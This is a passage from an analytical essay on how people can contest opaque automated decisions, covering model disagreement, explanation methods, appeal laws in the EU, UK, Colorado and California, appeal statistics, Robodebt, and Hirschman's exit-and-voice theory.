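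This evidence suits incomprehensible systems because people only have to count the 100 models' answers, not understand the models. The 0.38 is a lower bound on how often the bank's way of building models would get her case wrong. It is not the chance that this particular rejection is wrong, which depends on which answer is correct, and the split doesn't settle that. The bound also can't exceed 0.5, so it can never show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Nor does a bound of zero prove the bank right, since 100 models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement among models as evidence that can justify a reversal. Reversing every such decision automatically would go too far, but a 62–38 split does suggest that the bank has little basis for either answer and that a person should look at the case.

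Wrong input data gives an applicant a more direct argument. The bank may have missed her new job, counted the same debt twice, or picked up a court judgment against someone with the same name. If she can prove the true facts, and the model approves her once the bank enters them, the original decision is epistemically contestable. This argument assumes that the model is right when its data is right, which the bank can hardly deny without questioning the model it relies on. The applicant still needs to see what is on file and to have what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, the chance to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

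She may also know something relevant that was not among the model's inputs. If software flags a student's answers as cheating, the student can produce earlier drafts and a version history. An accusation that was reasonable given the answers alone may no longer be reasonable once someone has seen the drafts. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that applicants for government benefits be able to present factors that the automated process left out but that are relevant to the legal test, such as medical necessity for a disability benefit.

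Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that, on average, the best possible model using more features makes no more normatively incorrect decisions than the best possible model using fewer. But the proof is about features that the decision maker has for everyone, whereas an appellant chooses which facts to submit and will leave out the ones that hurt her. The bank has no model that takes her extra facts into account, so a person has to judge how much they matter. This is especially hard when the original model is incomprehensible, because the reviewer can't tell whether the model's output already reflects the same information indirectly.

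| Evidence | What the applicant supplies | What the decision maker must release | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | Nothing beyond the request | How many of the models would have decided each way | The data are accurate, and the model used is no better than the others |
| Wrong input data | Proof of the true facts | The data on file, and the model's answer to corrected data | The model is right when its data are right |
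| Overlooked facts | The facts, and a reason they matter | Which facts the model used | Both sides agree on what the facts are supposed to establish |

None of this requires the applicant to understand the model, but the decision maker has to cooperate. Training extra models costs money, what-if access may expose trade secrets, and somebody has to read the additional evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a decision maker who cannot support such appeals perhaps should not automate the decision. They also assume that both sides want the same thing, since the bank gains by lending to people who will repay. They leave open who should provide the evidence when their interests conflict.

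### Enough for a review or enough to win

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, start from the conflict between company and applicant. A company that made a mistake may prefer that the applicant never find it, because the company could lose trust or money. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable once the person has enough information to trigger a review by showing a serious possibility of error, even if that information is not enough to overturn the decision.

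This lower bar makes some explanations more useful, especially when the complaint is about discrimination. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him if he were white and otherwise identical. His complaint is that race affected the result at all, so he doesn't have to show that the model misjudged his ability. The counterfactual is direct evidence that race did affect the result in his case. This doesn't contradict the proofs about loans, because Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside and ask only whether a decision is accurate by the decision maker's own standard.

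However, the applicant needs the right counterfactual. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking every combination of changes, and ten protected characteristics with one alternative each produce 1,023 combinations. An employer that chooses which explanation to give can offer a true but useless one, such as that the applicant would have got the job with a PhD.

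A person may need a good deal of background knowledge to use even the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose case against the use of personality tests in hiring concerned his bipolar disorder. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to connect his score to his illness and show that the illness was irrelevant to the work. They also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. To argue that he is an exception, he has to know how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

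Huang and Grote think counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding plain errors in the data. Their example is Aisha, who is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. An explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention the ratio, and it might mention her savings instead. It is easier to show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

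Huang and Grote's remedy resembles what-if access. People should be able to put their own questions to the model, and case workers should help them choose which to ask. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer private information. Even without understanding the model, a case worker who has seen fifty appeals will have some idea which questions tend to uncover mistakes. But the town would have to pay for that help, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable.

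### Contesting a diagnosis

Huang and Grote assume that a machine makes the whole decision. In medicine a clinician usually makes it with advice from a machine, so a patient may also need to know what the clinician did with the advice. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, include this among four kinds of information that patients need:

- **Data:** what personal data the system used, and where they came from.
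- **Bias:** what data the developers trained the system on, who labeled them, and what tests for bias anyone has run.
- **Performance:** how accurate the system is and how anyone measured that, which indicators mattered most, what the alternative diagnoses were, and what would lead to reconsideration.
- **Division of labor:** what the system did, what the clinicians did, and who is responsible.

Ploug and Holm break these down into thirteen requirements. Hospitals would have to tell every patient that they had used AI advice, and have the rest of the information ready for anyone who contests it. Ploug and Holm stress that this is much less demanding than requiring a model that a person could work through step by step, so hospitals could comply without giving up their most accurate systems.

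A hospital could provide most of the list without knowing how the model works, including where the data came from and who is responsible. The exception is the key indicators behind the diagnosis, because any list of them may be a misleading simplification if the system is incomprehensible. Much of the rest describes the system in general. A patient who learns that nobody tested it on people of her ethnicity has a good reason to ask for a review, but she hasn't shown that her own diagnosis is wrong. The data on file and the alternative diagnoses are more useful for that.

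*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) argues that output from explanation methods will only rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a diagnosis. A patient is more likely to object because her neighbor had the same symptoms and a different diagnosis, or because the system relies on a test she never had. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about what patients would ask, not on a survey of patients. Medicine is also a favorable case for this argument, because clinicians are supposed to act in the patient's interest. Ploug and Holm suggest that people may need more information in finance and law, where decision makers also weigh other interests against theirs.

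### Making the institution give its reasons

An appeal could require the institution to defend its decision instead of giving the affected person more evidence. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael et al., 2025) proposes a structured dialogue that treats both the model and the organization using it as a black box. The institution has to justify the decision under agreed norms rather than explain how the model reached it. For example, "We considered your age" may explain why a lender refused a loan, but it justifies the refusal only if the norms allow the lender to consider age in that way.

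Suppose a lender refuses a woman a youth loan. The lender can begin by asserting, without giving a reason, that the refusal is correct. She can dispute this by asserting the opposite, which forces the lender to give a reason. The lender answers that she is over 18. She replies that there is an exception for unemployed people under 25. The lender points to an identity card that shows she is 26. Whoever runs out of arguments first loses, so she loses unless she can show that the card is wrong or that the lender misread it.

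A person appealing a decision can challenge the data, the algorithm or the result, and can argue from facts, norms, values or similar cases. Bare assertions are the weakest arguments, and observed facts are generally the strongest. The institution sets the list of permitted arguments, although Dignum and colleagues say people could contest that list too. A prototype of an automated arbitrator exists, but the proposal still needs testing in real disputes.

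This would be a considerable improvement for the mother in the town. She could ask why her payment is $480, and the town would lose if it had no answer. But the town might win with a reason that had nothing to do with how the scheme set the payment. That may be acceptable where the norms settle the answer, as they do for the youth loan, because the refusal is correct however the model reached it. If the town's norms require only that payments reflect need, however, the town could defend $480 and $610 equally well.

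### When there is no agreed right answer

Every method so far relies on a standard of correctness that both sides share. Whether the driver paid for parking or the patient has the disease is a matter of fact. Nobody can observe in advance whether a borrower will repay, but the bank and the applicant agree that repayment is what matters. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also dispute the standard itself. A student might argue that schools shouldn't punish the use of AI in exams at all, or that a school accepts too high a risk of accusing innocent people. Their framework takes the school's principles and its tolerance for error as given.

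Some parts of the benefits scheme do have such a standard, including the number of children on file. If the scheme predicts that the mother will keep up with her rent on $480 and she falls behind, the prediction was wrong. But nothing that happens later can show that the correct payment was $550, because the amount also depends on how much weight the town gives to rent, childcare and disability when it can't pay for everything.

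Building 100 alternative schemes would not solve this. The town could call them equally good only by some measure, such as how many families fall behind on rent, and a resident who thinks benefits should reward work could reject that measure and therefore the comparison. If the council adopted a measure anyway, appeals would be easier to decide, but they would settle only whether the town had applied it correctly to each household. A resident who objected to the measure itself would have to take that up with the council.

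## How appeal rights work in law and in practice

Suppose the scheme's file says the mother has two children instead of three, a mistake nobody could dispute. She should win an appeal, but she first has to learn that software set her payment, get enough of an explanation to find the mistake, file the appeal, and reach a reviewer with the power to change the result. Then the town has to pay her the missing money.

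Her rights at each step depend on where she lives. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of the article. In the United States, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's earlier AI law, and California has a new law on discipline and dismissal at work (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

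| Law | Applies from | Decisions it covers | Human review | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Serious decisions that software makes alone | On request, if the decision rests on a contract or consent; otherwise the authorizing law sets the safeguards | Regulators and courts |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | Serious decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request | Regulator and courts |
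| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Decisions in listed fields, including public benefits, that software materially influences | On request after a bad outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Attorney general only |
| California, SB 947 | July 2027 | Discipline and dismissals that rest mainly on software | Before every such decision | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

The UK and Colorado have moved from restrictions that apply before a decision toward rights that people can use afterwards. EU law forbids fully automated decisions unless an exception applies. UK law now permits them, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records, which a scheme with disability payments would probably use. The UK regulator describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults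 on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Colorado's earlier law required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The new law drops that requirement, according to the National Law Review, though the state's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The EU may follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. Member states seem reluctant. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law passes.

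### Learning that software made the decision

Some Uber drivers lost their income without anyone having looked at their case. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for this in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case. Software had blocked drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for poor customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that this went on from 2018 to 2022, and that the Dutch authority also faulted Uber for not telling drivers enough about it. Uber has appealed. It says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

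The drivers at least knew their accounts had stopped working. A family whose payment was too low from the start sees nothing change, so it may never suspect a mistake. People also need to know they have rights. In a survey by the Dutch authority, which PPC Land also reports, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

Some notice requirements are more likely than others to reach the people affected. A California employer that relies mainly on software to dismiss an employee will have to say so in a separate written notice when it announces the dismissal. In Colorado, an organization has to give notice before it uses the software, but a prominent public notice, such as a link near an application form, is enough. Someone filling in a benefits form could easily scroll past that link.

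An organization may also argue that its software did not make the decision. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a German credit agency's score of how likely she was to repay. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the woman could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency denied having decided anything.

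The same thing could happen in the town, where the company calculates payments and caseworkers approve them. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 would still cover the scheme if caseworkers almost always approved the company's figure. In the UK, the answer would depend on whether the caseworkers' involvement was "meaningful", a term that ministers can define further by regulation. Colorado's law avoids most of this argument because it applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, even if a person makes the final decision.

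### Getting reasons

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because the customer could not use it, but an account of how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

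It is unclear what this requires of an incomprehensible scheme. The company could tell the mother what she would have received with three children, but not the principles behind the figure, because nobody knows them. The scheme can comply if that figure is enough, but if the principles are also required, the EU may in effect have banned incomprehensible systems from making such decisions alone.

British organizations may face the same problem. In its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK Information Commissioner's Office wants people to receive an explanation of their own result, not a general description of the system. It also says organizations must understand the rules or factors behind their automated decisions well enough to explain them. A list of factors is easier to produce than a rule, but it may be a poor guide to how the system combined them.

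Colorado requires less. Within thirty days of a bad outcome, the organization must describe the decision in plain language and say what role the software played. On request, it must also name the system and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data. The mother would learn that the scheme uses household size, but she would have to request her own data separately to learn that it has her household's size wrong. California's law has a similar weakness. An earlier version of SB 947, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) preserves, would have entitled workers to a copy of the last twelve months of data about them. The final version entitles employees only to a "meaningful, objective description" of it. An employee might not recognize from a description that the software has counted a week of sick leave as unauthorized absence.

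Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful reasons when an organization uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses eligibility for public benefits, in making a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a person made the final decision, but it does not entitle anyone to have the decision reconsidered. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved a set of changes to the Act in June 2026, so Article 86's scope and start date are worth checking in the amended text.

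### Filing the appeal

Most people who could appeal don't. The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the public Medicare program. These plans often require doctors to get the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, at least in part. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but these figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

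The share of denials appealed was 7.5% in 2019 and has risen since. In 2024 it ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. KFF calls the appeals process complicated and time-consuming, which may deter sick people in particular. Patients also have doctors who can write the appeal and know what evidence an insurer wants, whereas the mother in the town may have nobody to help her.

Appeals can be much easier to file. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to offer a free electronic way to complain. Platforms cannot decide these complaints by software alone. The European Commission counted about 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged in roughly two years from 2024, of which platforms reversed about 50 million, or 30%. Users probably complain so often partly because clicking a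 button takes little effort. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so users still accept or overlook the great majority.

### Reaching a reviewer who can change the result

The new laws are meant to prevent reviewers from just repeating the software's answer. Colorado requires that the reviewer have training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also look at the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. The ICO's draft guidance is similar, and adds that checking a random sample of decisions is no substitute for reviewing a case when the person affected asks.

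A Colorado reviewer could handle the mother's complaint by checking three birth certificates. If she complained instead that $480 was too little for a family with her rent, the reviewer would need to know the main factors behind the figure, and the company may be unable to name them. The law would then call for a review that nobody could carry out. The organization might respond that such a review was not "commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define.

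Even a reviewer with the right powers may trust the software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), found that people who made predictions with an algorithm's help could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own.

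The problem may not be specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

These experiments tested people making a decision with advice in front of them. A reviewer who hears an appeal is in a better position, because somebody has given them a reason to doubt the first answer, and often new evidence. Insurers' reviewers do reverse most of the denials that patients appeal. It might also help to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has reached one independently. That would work for a mammogram, but not for a benefit payment that nobody knows how to calculate by hand.

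Reviewers' incentives matter too. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent body. Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic step. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest insurers in these markets reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. A federal inspector general has suggested that insurers review denials more carefully when they know an outsider will check.

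That is plausible, but the markets also differ in their patients, their services and how well doctors document requests. Reversal rates vary even more between insurers within a market. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed over 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 40%. A high rate can mean that reviewers are fair or that the first decisions were careless, so a regulator should not judge an appeals system by its reversal rate alone.

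### Getting a remedy

A person can convince a reviewer and still get no remedy. UK law requires organizations to let people contest decisions, but Articles 22A to 22D do not specify when a challenge must succeed, which makes this a procedural standard in Kaminski and Urban's terms. Colorado comes closer to a substantive rule because people can have factually incorrect data corrected, but the right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The mother can get her third child added to the file, but she still needs the review to get her payment recalculated.

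She also has to pay rent while she waits. The ICO's draft gives organizations a month to respond, and two more if the request is complex. Neither the UK articles nor Colorado's law requires them to suspend the decision in the meantime. By contrast, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits, because someone without income may be unable to wait for a hearing afterwards.

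If an organization ignores the rules, the mother may be unable to do much herself, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give violators sixty days to fix a problem before taking action, if a fix is possible. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year of extra work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In California, the penalty is $500 per violation, and lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. They kept a rule that helps employees who cannot see inside the software. Once a case establishes that an employer used the software to dismiss someone, the employer must show either that it did not rely mainly on the software or that it followed the law.

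A large fine also does not compensate the people harmed. Uber's €825 million fine would go to the Dutch state, so drivers have to claim compensation separately.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

An appeal might have some value even to a person who gets no money from it, if it makes her feel fairly treated. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues tested this with 267 people in a loan scenario. People who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer, and explanations made participants feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight of the algorithm made a difference by itself.

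Other results are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, showed social media users several designs for appealing an account suspension. None made the decision seem fairer than offering no appeal. How an appeal is run may explain some of the difference in results. Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, found that people prefer a quick human review that they can take part in. Many real appeals are slow and impersonal.

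These participants were all judging decisions in a study, and people who have lost their rent money may react differently. More importantly, an appeals process can seem fair without correcting many mistakes. A designer who only wanted to calm people down could offer a sympathetic hearing to everyone who asked for one, expecting that few would.

### How many mistakes appeals correct

The number of mistakes that appeals correct is

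wrong decisions × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose an insurer or a benefits office wrongly denies 1,000 people. If 11% of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, 88 people get the right result (1,000 × 0.11 × 0.80) and 912 wrong denials stand. Even reviewers who made no mistakes would correct only 110 denials, while doubling the share of people who appeal would correct 176 at the same 80% success rate.

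| Safeguard | Wrong denials corrected | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals: 11% appeal, 80% succeed | 88 | 912 |
| The same, with outside review of every rejected appeal | At most 110 | At least 890 |
| Twice as many appeals | 176 | 824 |
| Automatic review of every denial, catching 30% of mistakes | 300 | 700 |
| Automatic review of every denial, catching 80% of mistakes | 800 | 200 |
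| Successful collective challenge to a flaw behind 600 denials, and individual appeals for the rest | 635 | 365 |

Automatic review does better because it doesn't wait for anyone to file. The reviewers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes they review, since nobody has told them what to look for or sent them new evidence, but they only have to catch more than 8.8% to beat individual appeals. Automatic review is also more expensive. If the 1,000 wrong denials are among 5,000 denials in total, somebody has to review all 5,000, and may wrongly reverse some of the 4,000 that were right. Medicare Advantage's automatic outside review is much cheaper because it covers only appeals that the insurer has rejected, so it does nothing for people who never appealed.

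California's SB 947 makes review automatic. Before an employer dismisses someone mainly because of a software result, a person has to corroborate that result, and if they can't, the employer may not use it. This protects employees who would never have appealed. But the reviewer may rely on the same data the software used, and the law doesn't require anyone to hear from the employee first. If the software has confused an employee with a colleague of the same name, the reviewer could look up the colleague's record and wrongly corroborate the result.

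The real figures for Medicare Advantage fit the same pattern. Of 4.1 million denials in 2024, patients or doctors appealed about 470,000, and insurers reversed about 380,000. Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some reversals may reflect paperwork missing from the first request rather than a bad decision. But if only a quarter of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 900,000 mistakes would still stand, more than twice the number of denials reversed on appeal.

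This calculation treats each case separately, but an organization could instead learn from the appeals it loses. If the benefits office reverses 88 of 110 appeals, it has good reason to look for a fault that also affects people who never complained. The ICO's draft guidance recommends this and says that frequent reversals may point to a problem with the system, but whether an organization looks depends on whether it wants to find one.

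### A simple rule that survived years of appeals

Australia's government could have learned from appeals against the welfare program later known as Robodebt, but it did not. From 2015 to 2019, the program looked for people who had been overpaid. It used no modern AI, and its central mistake was simple. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office had only their income for a longer period, often a whole year. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight.

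Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. It would then send her a debt notice, and she would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

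Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such cases, found that averaging income could not by itself establish a debt, and he found the same in later cases. The department did not appeal these decisions to the tribunal's upper tier, which published its rulings. Because the lower tier did not publish its rulings, other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn of Carney's reasoning. The department corrected the debts of the people who had won but kept averaging other claimants' income.

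Going to court did not immediately help either. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Later that year, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action settlement then covered people who had never appealed. When the Federal Court approved it in 2021, the judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

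The main problem here was the lack of any mechanism for turning one person's successful appeal into a correction for everyone in the same position. Comprehension was a lesser problem, because Carney understood the rule well enough to show what was wrong with it more than two years before the government gave it up. Such a mechanism would matter even more for an incomprehensible scheme, because far fewer people would discover the flaw.

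### Challenging the system as a group

Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor, in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), argue that individual rights of appeal are not enough to protect the public's interest in how AI systems work, and that groups should be able to contest the systems themselves. If one flaw caused 600 of the 1,000 wrong denials, a single successful group challenge could correct all 600, and individual appeals at the usual rates would correct another 35 of the remaining 400. Even if the challenge had a one in five chance of succeeding, the expected number of corrections would be about 197, compared with 88 from individual appeals alone.

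A group can also see patterns that an individual can't. The mother knows only that her payment fell. A tenants' association that collected 300 residents' payment letters might find that payments had fallen mostly for people with irregular working hours. It could then ask the town to justify that pattern without knowing how the scheme works. A group could also argue about what the scheme should aim for, which an individual appeal usually takes as given. The tenants might object that the town judges the scheme by how many families fall behind on rent and ignores how many have to move away.

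The Uber case began in 2020, when a French human rights organization, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A driver acting alone would have found it hard to investigate a company with headquarters in Amsterdam and San Francisco. But a driver who lost an account in 2018 needed a remedy within weeks, and the fine came six years after the complaint and four years after the conduct had ended. Uber's appeal will delay the outcome further.

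Collective challenges therefore work best alongside individual appeals. They also depend on somebody choosing which flaws to challenge. A tenants' association will look for harm to tenants, and the teenager who sleeps on friends' sofas may again belong to no group that speaks for him. In a scheme with a fixed budget, more money for people with irregular hours means less for others, who may want to be heard before the town agrees to a correction.

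To make such challenges possible, the town would have to publish payments and reversals by type of household, in a form that protects privacy, and let organizations file complaints for residents who have not come forward. It would also have to apply any successful challenge to every household with the same problem, including those that never complained. Colorado's law requires none of this. It leaves systemic problems to the attorney general, whose office will gain less than half of a full-time position to look for them.

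## Leaving, and whether the threat to leave disciplines the designer

A group challenge can take years, and the mother's rent is due this month. If the town has kept the old benefits scheme open, she could go back to it without proving that anything is wrong with the new one. After eight months of payments, she knows more about the new scheme than she would have at the start. But leaving is also harder than refusing would have been, because she has signed a lease counting on the new payments, and the caseworker who knew her file has taken another job.

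Exit might get her out of a bad arrangement, and might also make the company improve it for everyone who stays. The second effect matters most to residents who can't leave, but it is much harder to bring about.

### How departures can make an organization recover

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts with an organization whose quality has slipped, perhaps through carelessness. Some customers leave and others complain. Managers learn of the problem from falling revenue or the complaints, then look for the cause.

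Whether the organization recovers depends on how many people leave and how fast. Managers may not notice if hardly anyone leaves, but if everyone leaves at once, the organization collapses before it can fix anything. Hirschman thought the best mixture was some alert customers, whose departure warns managers, and some inert ones, whose money keeps the organization going while it recovers.

To discipline a company, departures must also cause a net loss of customers. If three companies share the same fault, their unhappy customers may just switch among them, so that each company gains about as many as it loses. This could happen with towns that switched between benefits schemes that different companies had built on the same AI model.

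Hirschman developed the theory to explain why Nigeria's railways were losing traffic to trucks and had not improved after years of competition. Trucks were even taking peanuts from the north of the country to ports some 800 miles away, a distance over which trains should easily beat them. Hirschman argued that losing customers hurt the railways' managers very little because the national treasury covered the losses. Meanwhile, the shippers most likely to complain had switched to trucks, when otherwise they would have had to stay and press for better trains.

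The people who leave first are often the ones an organization most needs to hear from. A price rise first drives away customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a decline in quality may first drive away those who care about quality most, if they can find and afford something better. They would also have complained most persistently. Hirschman's example, which Taylor's *Exit Left* discusses at length, is parents who move their children from a declining public school to a private one. The public school loses some money, but the greater loss is of parents who would have fought to improve it.

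A little competition can therefore suit a lazy monopoly, because it takes away the customers who cause trouble and leaves the ones with nowhere else to go. Hirschman saw a similar pattern in Latin American rulers who were content to let their opponents go into exile.

Loyal members stay longer than their own interest suggests, and many use the time to press for change. Managers take their complaints more seriously if they believe these members would eventually leave if nothing changed. Few residents will feel loyal to a benefits formula, but some may feel loyal enough to the town to keep arguing about the formula.

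In a 1980 essay also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman reconsidered the costs of leaving and complaining. The book had generally treated leaving as free, except for loyal members, and complaining as costly. But people sometimes find protest rewarding in itself, which makes them more likely to complain than a comparison of costs would suggest.

### When leaving strengthened protest

Events in East Germany led Hirschman to revise his theory more substantially. For most of the state's existence, exit had weakened voice there. Millions of people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Afterwards, the government expelled some dissidents and let West Germany buy the freedom of others, so the opposition kept losing members.

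In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, published in 1993, Hirschman argued that flight and protest had combined to bring down the East German regime in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans that September, and thousands more crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. Around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9. People had often left quietly before, but now everyone could watch them go. Seeing this shook citizens who had been fairly loyal, and many who had no wish to leave began to demonstrate.

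East Germans had an unusually good place to go because West Germany was richer, spoke the same language and accepted them as citizens. Few people leaving an AI-designed arrangement will have anything comparable. But part of the mechanism could work in the town. If households return to the old scheme one at a time, each may assume that its problem is unusual. If the town published monthly departure numbers and the reasons people gave for leaving, the remaining residents would know that others were unhappy too.

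### When a designer has to take the threat seriously

The political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder turned Hirschman's theory into a formal model in 2017. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a critical review of such work, sets out the conditions under which a government gives way in that model. Let *L* be what the government takes from a citizen, *c* what leaving would cost her, and *D* what the government would lose if she left. It gives way only if

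*c* < *L* < *D*.

If *c* is larger than *L*, she is better off staying and putting up with the loss. If *D* is smaller than *L*, the government would rather keep what it took and let her go.

The same reasoning applies to the company. Suppose the old scheme would pay the mother $550 a month and going back would cost her $300 in fees and lost working hours. Spread over a year, that is $25 a month, so she gains by leaving only if her new payment drops below $525. If she would also go two months without any payment while the town processed the change, leaving would cost her $1,400 and the threshold would fall to about $433. The right to refuse guaranteed her the full $550, while the right to leave guarantees her only $550 minus the monthly cost of leaving, so anyone who can make leaving more expensive can also pay her less.

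The *D* in the formula depends on how the town pays the company. If the town pays a flat annual fee, the company loses nothing when she leaves. If the town pays for each enrolled household, the company loses the fee for her household, but it may still be better off if her case is complicated and costs more than that to handle. Her departure could also improve the scheme's published results.

In the model, people therefore have power over the government if it needs them and they can leave without losing much. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have moved its money abroad.

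*Taking Voice Seriously* objects that the model makes voice useless without a threat to leave. People who cannot escape a problem have the strongest reason to organize against it. If a government multiplies the price of water, protest may spread quickly because nobody can stop drinking it. Early protests also show the government how much people will tolerate, so it may back down long before anyone threatens its hold on power. On this account, governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, people do neither because they find leaving too hard and organizing not quite worth the trouble.

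Taylor describes a similar curve for the people most at risk. If leaving becomes a little easier, well-off people go first and the rest lose their best advocates. If it becomes easier still, the poorest can also leave, or at least threaten to, and they may end up safer than when everyone was stuck together. Taylor would therefore make leaving easier until everyone can afford it, with help such as relocation vouchers or a basic income. *Taking Voice Seriously* doubts that reformers can achieve this. Most families have only a few schools or hospitals within reach, so a voucher may leave them in the middle of the curve, where neither leaving nor speaking up works. Both curves come from theory, and nobody has measured where the middle begins for a benefits scheme.

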